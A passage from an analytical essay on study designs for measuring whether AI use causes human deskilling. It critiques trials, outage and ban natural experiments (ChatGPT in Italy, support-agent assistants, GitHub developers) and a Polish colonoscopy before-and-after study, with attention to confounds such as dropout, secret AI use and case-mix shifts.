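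The paper also has reporting problems. It describes the ChatGPT group's scores as more spread out, but reports a smaller standard deviation for that group (1.5, against 1.7 for the others). The university's waiver of ethics approval is dated October 2025, nine months after the last test. Neither problem shows that the result is wrong, but the trial needs replication before anyone relies heavily on it.

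Critics have raised more serious doubts about a larger study. In April 2026 the journal *Technology, Mind, and Behavior* published a paper by Sarah Baldeo on 1,923 adults who did work-like tasks with AI, and *Time* covered it. By June the journal was investigating the paper, according to Retraction Watch's *Journal investigating paper on cognitive impact of generative AI*. Researchers at the University of Bern had written that the results appeared to be mathematically impossible, and others had found that the paper cited a work that does not exist. Baldeo has since supplied a different reference, a corrected figure and proof of ethics approval. Whatever the journal decides, the study provides little evidence about lasting skill, because it measured confidence and reliance on AI, and Baldeo states that it makes no claim of cognitive decline.

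If I had to pick one difference to explain why Contractor and Reyes found a benefit and Barcaui a loss, I would guess time. Contractor and Reyes's students, at Middlebury, had 35 minutes in a lab with little else to do. Those with AI spent as long on the task as the others, but they spent less of that time writing and more of it reading and searching. Barcaui's students worked at home and could stop as soon as they had a talk ready. Contractor and Reyes warn that they estimated learning per unit of time, and that students who use AI to finish sooner might learn less overall.

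A larger trial fits this explanation. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomised access to an AI tutor in university courses with 2,379 students. In comparisons between sections of the same course, access lowered activity in the online learning system by 0.90 standard deviations and final grades by 0.37. Final grades often include work done at home, so they are a rougher measure of unaided performance than a supervised test.

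The wider literature is more favourable to AI. Deming's *The education of an AI skeptic* (2026) reviewed 75 studies of AI in education, most of them randomised, and classed 49 as broadly positive, 16 as mixed or null and 10 as negative. But few such experiments test people long afterwards. Contractor and Reyes cite only two others that measured retention, one after a day and one after a week. Both found a gain of 0.41 standard deviations.

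### Four weeks with no comparison group

In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), participants judged whether news items were real or fake in sessions over four weeks. In each session, they judged some items alone, discussed them with an AI system that presented evidence for the right answer, and then judged new items alone. The discussions improved their judgments by 21%, but their performance without AI on the new items fell by 15.3% over the study.

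This may be skill loss, but everyone in the study used AI, so there is no way to know how scores would have changed without it. The later items may have been harder, people may have become bored, or the most diligent may have left.

A fall of 15 percentage points is compatible with different effects of prior AI use, depending on how scores would have changed in a group that did all the same tests without ever using AI. If that group's scores had also fallen by 15 points, the effect would be zero. If they had stayed level, the effect would be −15 points, and if they had risen by five points from practice, the effect would be −20.

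Participants in the study also judged items at the start of each session, before talking to the AI. A lasting loss of skill should lower these scores as well as those from straight after a discussion. According to Trattner's summary of the results, the scores at the start showed no detectable improvement over the weeks. A decline only in the later part of each session would suggest tiredness or reduced effort. Even if both sets of scores fell, the items might have become harder, and checking this would require a comparison group without AI.

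### Trattner's protocol

Trattner proposes an experiment on fact-checking that would measure both the effect of prior use and the tool-removal cost. It has four steps:

1. Everyone judges a set of claims without AI, which gives a baseline.
2. The researchers randomly assign people to one of four kinds of practice. In one, the AI gives its verdict before the person has judged the claim. In another, it shows evidence and asks for a judgment first. A third group checks claims by hand, and a fourth spends the same amount of time on something unrelated.
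3. Straight after practice, people in the two AI groups judge more claims. A separate random draw decides when they have the assistant, which makes it possible to estimate the tool-removal cost. Trattner calls this step a probe.
4. After 7 to 14 days, everyone judges new claims without AI. Differences between the groups give the effect of prior use.

Including one group that practises by hand and another that doesn't practise allows both comparisons described at the start. The separate draw in step 3 avoids the flaw in Trattner's own study of health claims, where the unaided claims always came last.

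People also learn from the probe itself. Those who have the assistant during it see more advice, and those without it get extra practice at working alone, as do any other groups that take a matching unaided test at this point. The delayed test would then measure the combined effect of the original practice and the probe. Trattner's solution is to let a random part of every group skip the probe. Researchers can use the people who skip it to get a clean estimate of the effect of prior use, and the rest to estimate how much performance drops when the tool is removed. This needs more participants, so a small study may do better to drop the probe.

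Trattner's study of health claims randomised 552 American adults, and 474 came back after a median of eight days to judge 16 new claims. The odds of a correct judgment were 0.79 times as high among people who had seen evidence first as among those who had seen the AI's answer first (95% interval 0.62 to 1.00, P = 0.052). If the answer-first group got 70% right, the interval runs from the evidence-first group scoring about 11 percentage points lower to the two groups scoring the same. Because the result isn't statistically significant, people could easily misread it as showing no difference.

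The result also did not meet Trattner's standard for calling the two kinds of practice equivalent, which required the whole 90% interval for the difference to lie between −5 and +5 points. The comparison therefore remains unresolved.

Meeting that standard takes a large sample. Scores on Contractor and Reyes's ten-question test had a standard deviation of about 19 points. With that much variation, a simple comparison would need roughly 250 people per group at the final test to have an 80% chance of showing equivalence within five points, even if the true difference were zero. If 30% of people drop out, the study would have to recruit more than 350 per group. Of the experiments described here that included a group that never used AI, only the trial of the course tutor was that large.

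### What goes wrong as studies get longer

Random assignment makes groups comparable at the start, but they can become less comparable if people drop out before the later test. Contractor and Reyes paid $5 to students who attended only the first session and $50 to those who attended both, and lost only 3% of them. Trattner's study lost 14% over about eight days, and Barcaui's lost 29% over 45 days. Similar numbers left each of Barcaui's groups (17 with ChatGPT and 18 without), which is reassuring, but struggling students may have dropped out of one group and busy, successful students out of the other.

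Dropout could have changed the size of Barcaui's 11-point gap, but it probably didn't create it. For the gap to disappear, the missing ChatGPT users would have needed to average about 70% if the missing students from the other group had averaged 44%. Among the students who took the test, the ChatGPT users did worse, so a reversal of that size seems unlikely.

Repeated tests might prevent some of the skill loss they are meant to measure, because recalling something helps people remember it. In a year-long study with monthly tests, people who otherwise do everything with AI would get 12 sessions of unaided practice that they would not get in normal life. Researchers can check for this effect by testing a random part of each group only at the end.

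The tests must also be comparable. Contractor and Reyes reported in a March 2026 draft, with 210 students, that about 110% of the initial benefit remained after a week. In the July version, they reported 76%. The figures differ mostly because the March one compares standard deviations and the July one compares percentage points. Scores varied more on the five-question test than on the ten-question test, as expected with fewer questions, so a gap of 6.7 points on the short test and a gap of 5.1 points on the long one both equal 0.27 standard deviations. Neither version reliably measures how much people forgot. Trattner recommends rotating matched sets of questions, so that some people get set A at the start and set B at the end, and others get the reverse.

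The hardest problem over a long period is keeping the comparison group away from AI. Contractor and Reyes had two proctors in each lab for an hour. Barcaui's students worked at home for two weeks, and nobody monitored whether the comparison group used AI, although most of them were frequent users of ChatGPT or similar tools. Deming describes a Brown University course that supposedly banned AI, where students averaged 96% on a take-home exam and 49% on a later supervised exam. The exams were different and many students dropped the course in between, but the case gives little reason to trust an unenforced ban. A year-long study would have to keep the comparison group away from AI every day, and some workers won't agree to go without it.

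Suppose a year of AI use lowers people's unaided scores from 70% to 60%. Everyone in the AI group uses the assistant, and some people in the comparison group secretly use it just as much and lose the same ten points. Group assignment affects scores only through AI use.

| Comparison group secretly using AI | Comparison group's average | AI group's average | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 60% | −10 points |
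| 30% | 67% | 60% | −7 points |
| 60% | 64% | 60% | −4 points |

If 30% of the comparison group secretly uses the assistant, the group's average is 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 60 = 67%, so the measured effect shrinks from ten points to seven. If researchers know the share of secret users, they can divide the measured effect by the difference in use between the groups, which gives −7 ÷ (1 − 0.3) = −10 points. The same method corrects for people who ignore the assistant. When the effect varies from person to person, the result is the average effect for people whose use depended on which group they were in.

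In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, the share of students using AI was 67 percentage points higher in the AI group than in the other group. The benefit of having access was 6.7 points, which implies a benefit of about ten points from using it. In Barcaui's trial, if 30% of the control group had secretly used AI, the true loss would be nearer 16 points than the measured 11, so secret use can't explain the loss.

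Removing the secret users from the analysis can make the estimate worse. Suppose they are weaker students who would have averaged 60% even without AI. The remaining 70% of the comparison group would then average about 74%, while the AI group would still include its own weaker students and average 60%. The measured effect would be −14 points, which is further from the true effect of −10 than the uncorrected estimate of −7.

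Dividing by the difference in use also can't restore lost precision. Detecting a seven-point effect as reliably as a ten-point one takes about twice as many people. Researchers also can't do the division without knowing how many of the comparison group used AI. Asking people isn't enough, since those who broke the rules have a reason to deny it. Screen recordings or supervised practice sessions would give a better figure, at least for the hours they cover.

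## Outages and bans as natural experiments

In a natural experiment, researchers use an event they did not arrange, such as a software failure or a government ban. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2024) did this at a company whose support staff occasionally lost their AI assistant for a few minutes or hours. They studied 5,172 customer-support agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions from small American businesses by text chat. The company gave some of them an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-3, mostly over the autumn and winter of 2020–21. It suggested replies, which the agent could use, edit or ignore. Access raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15%.

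The assistant's developer kept reports on its worst failures, and the researchers used these to find periods when a large share of chats had no suggestions. In normal hours, 30 to 40% of chats had none, but on the morning of 10 September 2020 the share rose to almost 100% after an engineer crashed the system with a load test. Some outages were partial. Some failures affected only one server, and people who had logged in before a crash might keep the assistant while colleagues who logged in later did not have it.

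Compared with before agents had the assistant, chats were 10–15% shorter when it was working and 15–25% shorter during outages. Agents who lost the assistant after one month were hardly faster than before they had it, but those who lost it after three months were clearly faster. The improvement was mostly among agents who had followed many of its suggestions in their first month. Those who had mostly ignored the suggestions were no faster during outages, even after months of access.

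This is evidence of learning. If agents had only been copying suggestions, their chats should have returned to the old length when the suggestions stopped. The developer had given extra weight to the best agents' conversations when training the assistant, so its users may have picked up those agents' habits, such as asking more questions before proposing a solution. They may also have saved some of the assistant's better replies, which would help during an outage but would not show much skill.

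The estimates are noisy, though, because outages were rare. Taken literally, they mean that removing the assistant made agents faster. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that the chats during outages may have differed from other chats, which seems at least as likely an explanation. They also had no record of whether each chat solved the customer's problem, so some chats may have been short because the agent gave up early.

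Nobody randomised who followed the suggestions, so comparing agents who followed them with agents who ignored them has the same weakness as other comparisons between heavy and light users. The agents also kept practising, because they still had to talk to the customer and decide what to send. The result is therefore weak evidence about people whose assistant does the entire job.

### Comparing people within the same outage

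An outage on its own measures only the tool-removal cost. To learn about the effect of prior use, researchers have to compare people with different exposure times while the assistant is down for all of them. A simple model of this is

Score = α + β × Outage + γ × Months + δ × (Outage × Months) + error

Outage is 1 if the assistant is down for that person and 0 if it is working. Months is the number of months the person has been using the assistant.

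- α is the average score of new users when the assistant is working.
- β is the change in new users' scores when it fails, so their tool-removal cost is −β.
- γ is the change in assisted scores with each month of use.
- δ is the change in the effect of an outage with each month of use.

During an outage, the score is α + β + (γ + δ) × Months. Unaided performance therefore changes by γ + δ per month, which is the relevant figure for skill.

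It is tempting to look only at δ, which shows whether outages hurt long-time users more. Suppose new users score 80% with the assistant and 65% without it, as the fact-checker did in her first week, and assisted scores rise by one point a month. After ten months, the assisted score is 90%, and three values of δ give three different outcomes:

| δ (points per month) | Drop during an outage after ten months | Unaided score after ten months |
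|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 points | 75% |
| −1 | 25 points | 65% |
| −2 | 35 points | 55% |

In the second row, outages have become much more disruptive only because people have become better at using the assistant. They are exactly as good without it as they were at the start. Long-time users do worse unaided only in the third row.

Researchers should compare new and long-time users during the same outage because outages differ. If the new users' scores come from an outage on a quiet morning and the long-time users' scores come from one on a busy afternoon, differences between the customers could explain the gap in scores. Researchers who combine several outages can account for this by giving each outage its own baseline in the model. With these baselines, they can't separate β from whatever else was happening during an outage that hit everybody, but they can still estimate γ + δ.

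That sum equals the monthly effect of prior use only if people with long and short exposure would otherwise have scored the same. In customer support they wouldn't, because agents improve with experience. Those who never had the assistant went from solving about 1.8 problems per hour when they started to about 2.5 after eight to ten months, so agents with more months of AI use may simply have been in the job longer. Brynjolfsson and colleagues address this in their main analysis by adjusting for time in the job and by comparing each agent with their own earlier performance and with agents who didn't have the assistant. The agents without it are essential because, among users alone, everyone's exposure grows by one month every month, so a model that follows the same people over time can't separate the effect of exposure from the effect of anything else that changes steadily.

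The gain with the assistant working stayed roughly flat after the first two months, while unaided chats kept getting faster. The loss from removing the tool therefore shrank, and an outage wiped out most of the gain at one month but not at three. Partial outages can't easily explain this pattern, because if many "outage" chats had still come with suggestions, agents should have been faster during outages in the first month too.

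### Italy's ChatGPT ban

On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered a block on ChatGPT over privacy concerns. Access returned four weeks later. Two groups of researchers used the ban to study programmers on GitHub, a website where people store code and work on it together. Both groups used difference-in-differences to compare Italian users with users in nearby countries, but they reached different conclusions.

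*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) found that the ban had no systematic effect on overall output or on the output of experienced developers. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) found that output fell by 6.4% during the ban, which it describes as a 6.4% productivity gain from access.

| | Kreitmeir and Raschky | Bonabi and colleagues |
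|---|---|---|
| Users | Over 36,000 | 88,022 |
| Comparison countries | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
| Period | Four working days before the ban and four during it | Eight weeks before, four during, four after |
| Main measure of output | Whether a user did any productive activity on a given day | Projects created, code changes saved and changes proposed per week |
| All users | No detectable change | 6.4% fall |
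| Less experienced users | About 8% more likely to be active (newest half of accounts) | 15.2% fall (newest quarter of accounts) |
| Most experienced users | No detectable change in output, possibly fewer issues closed | No detectable change in output |

Bonabi and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the other study's short window, since software takes weeks to design, write and test. But their own weekly estimates don't fit that explanation. Output was 7.9% lower in the first week of the ban than in the week before it, the largest fall of the four weeks. That first week includes all four days on which Kreitmeir and Raschky found no overall change.

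The outcome measures may matter more. A developer who saves two changes a day instead of ten is just as active on a yes-or-no measure, but a count shows an 80% drop in output. But Kreitmeir and Raschky report broadly similar results with counts, so this probably isn't the whole explanation either. The choice of measure had already changed their findings once. The first version of their paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), reported a short-lived fall in software releases, a result that the later version replaced.

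The results for less experienced users are in opposite directions, and there are reasons to doubt both. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that these users' activity increased, but the increase is only marginally significant (P < 0.10). Their related finding that project owners accepted more of these users' proposed changes is much stronger. They suggest that ChatGPT had been giving beginners faulty code that took time to fix.

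The 15.2% fall looks large once non-users are taken into account. ChatGPT was four months old, and neither study has data on who used it. If 40% of the newest GitHub users relied on ChatGPT and all of them stopped using it, their output would have had to fall by 38% to lower the group's average by 15.2%. That is possible, but it would be a large effect for a free chatbot that wasn't built into anyone's code editor. Both studies also measure experience by the age of a GitHub account, so they may count a veteran programmer with a new account as inexperienced.

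Bonabi and colleagues also report that the ban lowered "skill acquisition", measured as the number of programming languages each developer used for the first time, by 8.4%. The estimate is significant only at the 10% level, and the 95% interval runs from a fall of about 17% to a rise of about 1%. Even before the ban, the measure varied by more than 8.4% from week to week. Relative to the comparison countries, it was 12% below the reference week in one week and 16% above it in another.

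Even a precise estimate would not show that people had learned less. Someone who publishes programs in an unfamiliar language because ChatGPT writes them will probably stop when ChatGPT becomes unavailable. AI help with code has since become very common on GitHub. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) collected almost 7.8 million code changes that 185,517 authors made over 13 months with help from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. When developers with such help start using a new language, the cause could be learning, delegation or both. A better test would ask developers to read or fix code in their new language without AI.

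Output is also an imperfect measure of skill because it depends on how much time people have, what they choose to publish and how far along a project is. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* that large AI gains in writing code shrank considerably by the time the software reached a release, because the later steps still depended on people. Two studies of the same outage could therefore get different answers if one counted saved code changes and the other counted releases.

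A more basic limitation is that neither study measures how long people had used ChatGPT. Both compare Italians with other Europeans, so at best they estimate the effect of losing the tool, diluted by everyone who didn't use it. A 6.4% fall is compatible with people having learned a great deal from four months of ChatGPT, learned nothing, or lost some of their skill. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers would need to know when each developer started using ChatGPT and compare early and late starters during the ban.

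Bonabi and colleagues' remaining result, a 9.6% rise in discussion and code review after the ban ended, is even harder to interpret. They compared the weeks after the ban with the weeks before it, and people had ChatGPT in both periods. They detected no fall in discussion and code review during the ban.

### Switching to another assistant

A ban or outage leaves people unaided only if they don't switch to an equivalent assistant. The two Italian studies disagree about whether people could switch during the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky state that Anthropic's Claude and Google's Bard remained accessible. Bonabi and colleagues checked the launch dates and found that both arrived after the ban, Bard in the European Union in July 2023 and Claude in Europe in May 2024. Their evidence is better on this point, though they checked only three products.

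They also tested whether people had switched to GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that was still available. If many had, output should have fallen less in languages that Copilot supported. It fell 5.2% in those languages and 8.5% in others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The simplest way around the ban was a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country. People who got around the ban would make its measured effect too small, just as secret AI users in a control group do. Bonabi and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by repeating their analysis on the first week alone, before VPN use was likely to have spread. But Kreitmeir and Raschky found that Italian searches for VPN services and use of the anonymity network Tor jumped suddenly in the days after the ban, so the first week may not have been much less affected than the rest.

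By 2026, switching to another AI model had become far easier. A US export-control directive suspended Claude Fable 5 for 19 days from 12 June 2026, three days after its release. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) followed 297 developers who had used it on GitHub. Before the suspension, 82.3% of their proposed code changes listed Fable 5 as a co-author. During the suspension, 0.9% did, and 74.6% listed Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat weaker model. The share of changes accepted within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable 5 was available, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to +4.3.

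That is useful evidence about the value of one model over another, but it shows almost nothing about unaided work, because hardly anyone seems to have worked without AI. The outcome is also a weak measure of skill, since developers accepted 95% of the sampled changes themselves, usually within half an hour.

Unlike the Italian studies' data, Hua's data show roughly when a developer began using Claude Code, because the tool normally adds a line to each change naming the model that helped. Developers can turn the line off, and it doesn't reveal use of other companies' assistants, but researchers could still use the rough start date to fit the outage-by-exposure model to an outage that affected every Claude model.

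Researchers can address switching by studying hours when several assistants fail together. If ChatGPT, Claude and xAI's Grok are all down, most people have lost their usual assistant and their first two substitutes. Such hours seem to be rare. Wenbin Wu's *AIDA* (2026) presents a registry of AI outages that includes 709 disruptions of between one and 24 hours at 17 companies that build AI models, with a combined duration of 2,586.5 hours. The 668 disruptions within the main study period covered 2,215 separate hours, so overlap can account for at most about 370 hours, spread across all 17 companies.

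Overlapping outages also tend to be harder to interpret. If several assistants fail together because they share a cloud provider, the user's other software might fail too, and a fall in performance would then partly reflect the loss of those ordinary tools. If one assistant fails first and its users overload another, some of them will have switched successfully before the second one fails.

Switching to another assistant during an outage especially distorts the comparison between long-term users and newcomers, which is the one that matters for skill. People who have used AI for years are more likely to pay for a second assistant and know how to use it. If they switch while newcomers work unaided, γ + δ will be too high, and long-term use will appear to build skill even if it has only made people more likely to keep a second assistant. The customer-support study largely avoids this problem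 because its agents could not switch to ChatGPT in 2020 and 2021.

### Busy hours and postponed work

Outages do not happen at random times, because heavy demand can cause them and users are often busy when demand is heavy. ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* reports that Ookla, a company that monitors internet services, analyzed user complaints and found that days with severe disruption across four major AI apps rose from six in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026, as business use grew. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51.

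If a rush of work lowers everyone's score by five points, an outage during the rush will seem to lower new users' scores by 20 points when the true figure is 15. The comparison between new and long-time users is still accurate, because both groups lose the same five points. It becomes biased if the rush affects the groups differently, for example because managers respond by giving the hardest cases to experienced staff.

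Researchers could restrict the analysis to outages with causes unrelated to demand, like the load test at the support company. Among the disruptions in Wu's registry with a stated cause, companies blamed 19% on overloaded capacity, 20% on changes to their own software or settings, and 27% on cloud services they depended on. But 95% of company status reports include no cause, so it is more practical to compare each outage with the same hours on nearby days and check whether people who don't use AI also did worse.

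Postponement is harder to deal with. Wu studied people who run automated trading programs on Ethereum, a blockchain whose public ledger records both the programs' release and their trades. An eight-hour outage at Anthropic or OpenAI cut the number of accounts releasing new trading programs to 67% of the usual level on the same day. The figure was 82% one day after the outage, 66% two days after, and 123% three days after. Releases of other kinds of program by the same accounts changed little, which makes a general disruption a less likely explanation.

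If the 123% estimate is accurate, about a quarter of the missing releases had reappeared by the third day. The 95% interval runs from 90% to 169%, so the rebound could be due to chance. Releases were 15% below normal over the four days. A study of only the day of the outage would have reported a fall of a third, and might have counted all of it as lost productivity. The ledger doesn't record who uses which assistant, so Wu could not tell whether users switched to another one.

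Programs already in operation kept trading at their normal rate, but a finished program needs no human skill to keep running. Wu compares this with the support agents who stayed fast during outages. The similarity is superficial because the agents had to do the work themselves.

A study of an outage can overstate people's skill if they postpone their hardest tasks. A programmer working without AI might complete 90% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones correctly. With five of each, she would average 70%. If she put off four of the hard ones until the assistant returned, she would average 83% on the remaining six. Someone who depends heavily on AI may postpone more than someone who doesn't, and would look more skilled as a result.

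Researchers can reduce the problem by tracking every task that arrived during the outage, including those finished later, or by choosing work that can't wait, such as live customer support chats. Customers in these chats expect an immediate answer, and the company assigned each chat to whichever agent was free, without sorting by difficulty.

Trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange fell by about 6% during eight major ChatGPT outages in 2023, according to Singapore Management University. The underlying study, *Does generative AI facilitate investor trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025), concludes that many investors rely on ChatGPT. It doesn't show whether they have become worse at analysing companies on their own, since someone who trades less during an outage may just be waiting for it to end.

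### How long people have to adapt

Natural experiments have an advantage over planned ones because nobody has to volunteer. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that more and more developers were declining to join its study of coding speed because they didn't want to work without AI. People who refuse probably gain the most from AI, and an outage affects them too. An outage also catches people unprepared, unlike a planned removal such as the four-day one in *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026).

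However, the surprise itself affects performance. *AI Downtime as Digital Disruption* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about a worldwide ChatGPT outage in December 2024, describes frustration, anxiety and jokes. People also have little reason to struggle with a difficult problem if they expect the assistant back within the hour. This is even more true of people who hand whole projects to an agent, since it may be sensible for them to wait until a short outage ends. A low score in the first hour is relevant to an employer worried about brief failures, but it is a poor predictor of what the same person could do after a week of unaided work.

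Longer interruptions give people time to recover old habits, and the effect can change as they do. In Kreitmeir and Raschky's study, the rise in activity among less experienced developers peaked two days into the ban and then shrank. Bonabi and colleagues write that novices' output had not fully recovered four weeks after the ban ended, although it was no longer significantly below its earlier level. If the shortfall was real, lack of access can't fully explain it, because the novices had ChatGPT back. They may have lost momentum on their projects, or Italian novices' output may have been diverging from the comparison group's for some other reason.

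But a longer interruption also gives people more time to find a VPN or subscribe to another assistant. Workplaces that approve only one assistant and block the rest may avoid this problem. Kreitmeir and Raschky note that many organisations already prohibit VPNs and Tor on their devices. If such an employer lost its assistant for several days, it could compare the work of new and long-time users on the first and last days, provided it had records of when each person started using the assistant and a steady supply of work that couldn't wait. A gap that closed within days would suggest that the long-time users were out of practice or unsettled, while one that stayed the same would be more consistent with a lasting difference in skill.

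## Polish colonoscopy: a before-and-after comparison and its changing patients

A before-and-after comparison measures the same people's unaided work before they start using AI and again afterwards. It needs only records of unaided work from both periods, not an experiment or an outage. The best-known study of AI and skill loss, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*), uses this design. It compared how often doctors at four Polish centres found precancerous growths without AI in roughly the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it.

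In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a camera through the large bowel to look for polyps. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer. The standard measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of procedures in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma or cancer. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. The AI system, made by Olympus, marks suspected polyps on the doctor's screen during the procedure.

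The centres introduced the system between 25 November and 14 December 2021 as part of a randomised trial. From then on, it switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the doctors kept doing unaided procedures while they got used to AI. The researchers left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the system arrived.

Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years in practice. In colonoscopies done without AI, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 (28.4%) before AI was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patient's age, sex and alarm symptoms such as bleeding, and for which doctor did the procedure. After adjustment, the odds of finding an adenoma in the second period were 0.69 times the odds in the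 first (95% interval 0.53 to 0.89).

The same doctors appear in both periods, so the study has the earlier unaided score that researchers need to distinguish lost skill from skill that was never learned. But it has no comparison group of doctors who went without AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the decline.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises the published objections. One is that two secondary outcomes, the number of adenomas per procedure and the number of advanced adenomas, did not fall significantly, which would be surprising if the doctors had lost skill. This objection is weak for adenomas per procedure, which fell by 20%, from 0.54 to 0.43, nearly the same as the 21% fall in the detection rate. The drop missed statistical significance (P = 0.071) because counts vary more from patient to patient than a yes-or-no measure does.

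Doctors found advanced adenomas, the larger or more abnormal ones, at nearly the same rate in both periods (0.062 and 0.063 per procedure). That is mildly reassuring for patients, but the confidence interval includes a fall of almost half. Large growths are also the ones a slightly less attentive doctor would be least likely to miss.

### Different patients

A case-mix shift is a change in the kind or difficulty of cases between periods, and it can look like a change in skill. Older people have more adenomas, so a centre that starts seeing younger patients will find fewer, however good its doctors are. The size of the effect is easy to work out for any factor that the researchers recorded:

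Change due to case mix = change in a group's share of patients × difference in detection between that group and the rest

Across both periods, the Polish doctors found adenomas in 14.8% of patients under 60 and 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over, a difference of 20.8 points. For age alone to explain a six-point fall, the share of older patients would have had to drop by about 29 percentage points (6.0 ÷ 20.8). The median age fell only from 62 to 59. Judging by the spread of ages, the share aged 60 or over probably fell from about 56% to 48%, which would lower detection by 1.7 points.

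The share of men rose from 38.0% to 45.4%. Doctors found adenomas in 30.2% of men and 22.6% of women, so this change should have raised detection by about half a percentage point. Together, age and sex account for roughly one of the six points.

Budzyń and colleagues respond to the worry about confounding in a similar way. They point out that the later patients included more men and were sedated more often (82%, up from 77%), which would normally raise detection, yet detection fell. They are right about men, but the effect is small. Sedation made almost no difference in their own data, where detection was 25.9% with it and 25.1% without. Their stronger evidence is that adjusting for patients' characteristics barely changed the odds ratio, which was 0.70 when they adjusted only for which doctor did the procedure and 0.69 once they added those characteristics.

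Standardisation is another way to deal with a case-mix shift. It recalculates one period's average as if that period had the other's mix of cases. The four centres are an example, because their shares of the procedures changed. The later figures here come from subtracting the first period's published counts from the totals.

| Centre | Before AI | After AI arrived, unaided | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
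| 1 | 29.4% (58 of 197) | 21.0% (33 of 157) | −8.4 |
| 2 | 21.7% (43 of 198) | 20.9% (23 of 110) | −0.8 |
| 3 | 39.7% (79 of 199) | 27.6% (53 of 192) | −12.1 |
| 4 | 22.9% (46 of 201) | 19.0% (36 of 189) | −3.8 |

Centre 3, which had the highest detection rate, supplied 25% of the procedures in the first period and 30% in the second. To remove the effect of this change, multiply each centre's later rate by its earlier number of procedures:

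(197 × 21.0% + 198 × 20.9% + 199 × 27.6% + 201 × 19.0%) ÷ 795 = 22.1%

The standardised rate is slightly lower than the actual 22.4%, so the fall becomes 6.3 points instead of 6.0. The changing mix of centres had made the decline look slightly smaller.

### What the records leave out

Adjustment and standardisation can correct only for recorded differences between patients. The statistical model put patients into two age groups, so it treated a 61-year-old and an 85-year-old alike. It also divided the reasons for a colonoscopy into alarm symptoms and everything else. The reason was unknown for over a third of patients (537 of 1,443), and that share rose from 35.1% in the first period to 39.8% in the second. The article gives P = 0.0090 for the overall difference in reasons between the periods, but its counts give about 0.09, so the published value looks like a misprint.

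The reason for a colonoscopy can affect the detection rate as much as the patient's age does. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) found polyps of at least 5 mm in 56% of Norwegian patients having a check-up after earlier polyps or cancer, 30% of those with symptoms and 16% of those with inflammatory bowel disease. If fewer of the Polish patients with no recorded reason were having such check-ups in the second period, detection would have fallen and the model could not have corrected for it.

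One reason to suspect such a change is that Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, for most of the year. The programme serves people aged 50 to 65 without symptoms of bowel cancer, and those aged 40 to 49 with an affected parent, sibling or child, according to *Program badań przesiewowych raka jelita grubego*, a description by the Polish cancer centre ŚCO Kielce. The study covered diagnostic colonoscopies, so neither period should include screening patients, but the suspension freed appointments that the centres filled from their waiting lists. Total procedures in the study rose from 795 before AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, including 734 with AI. The screening programme was closed for at least 65% of the days between AI's introduction and the end of the study.

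If the additional patients explain the whole fall in the unaided rate to 22.4%, the doctors must have found adenomas in only about 14% of them. This assumes that the centres saw their usual 795 patients plus 587 from the waiting list, or 42% of the total, and that the doctors were as good as ever and still found adenomas in 28.4% of the usual patients.

That is about the rate for patients under 60, but the additional patients can't all have been under 60, because the median age hardly changed. They would have to be healthier in ways the records don't show. Perhaps they had been at the back of the queue because their complaints were mild, or had already had a clear colonoscopy a few years before. This is possible, but the difference would have to be large. The suspension could also have had the opposite effect, if people in their fifties and sixties who had hoped for a screening appointment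 got a referral instead.

The increase in procedures may partly reflect how procedures were selected for the study. The centres contributed 197, 198, 199 and 201 procedures to the first period, which is surprisingly even if these were all the procedures that four separate clinics did in about three months. The article doesn't describe a limit of 200 per centre, but if the researchers applied one, the true increase was smaller. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a commentary for the American College of Gastroenterology, Zhou (2025) also finds that the article gives too little detail about how patients entered the study.

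The doctors' working conditions may have changed too. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that the near-doubling of procedures left doctors with less time or made them more tired. Whether it did depends on their total workload, which the study doesn't report. If diagnostic procedures replaced screening ones, the doctors may have been no busier than before. Osmani adds that new technology often brings other changes to how a clinic works.

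The most useful missing number is withdrawal time, the minutes a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the camera back out. If it had fallen in the second period, a rushed schedule or a loss of thoroughness would be a likely cause; otherwise, those explanations would look weaker. Budzyń and colleagues list both the missing withdrawal times and the suspension among their limitations.

They also argue that a short study protects against slow changes, since doctors with decades of experience should not drift much in six months. That is fair, but a short study can still be confounded by a sudden change around the time the AI is introduced.

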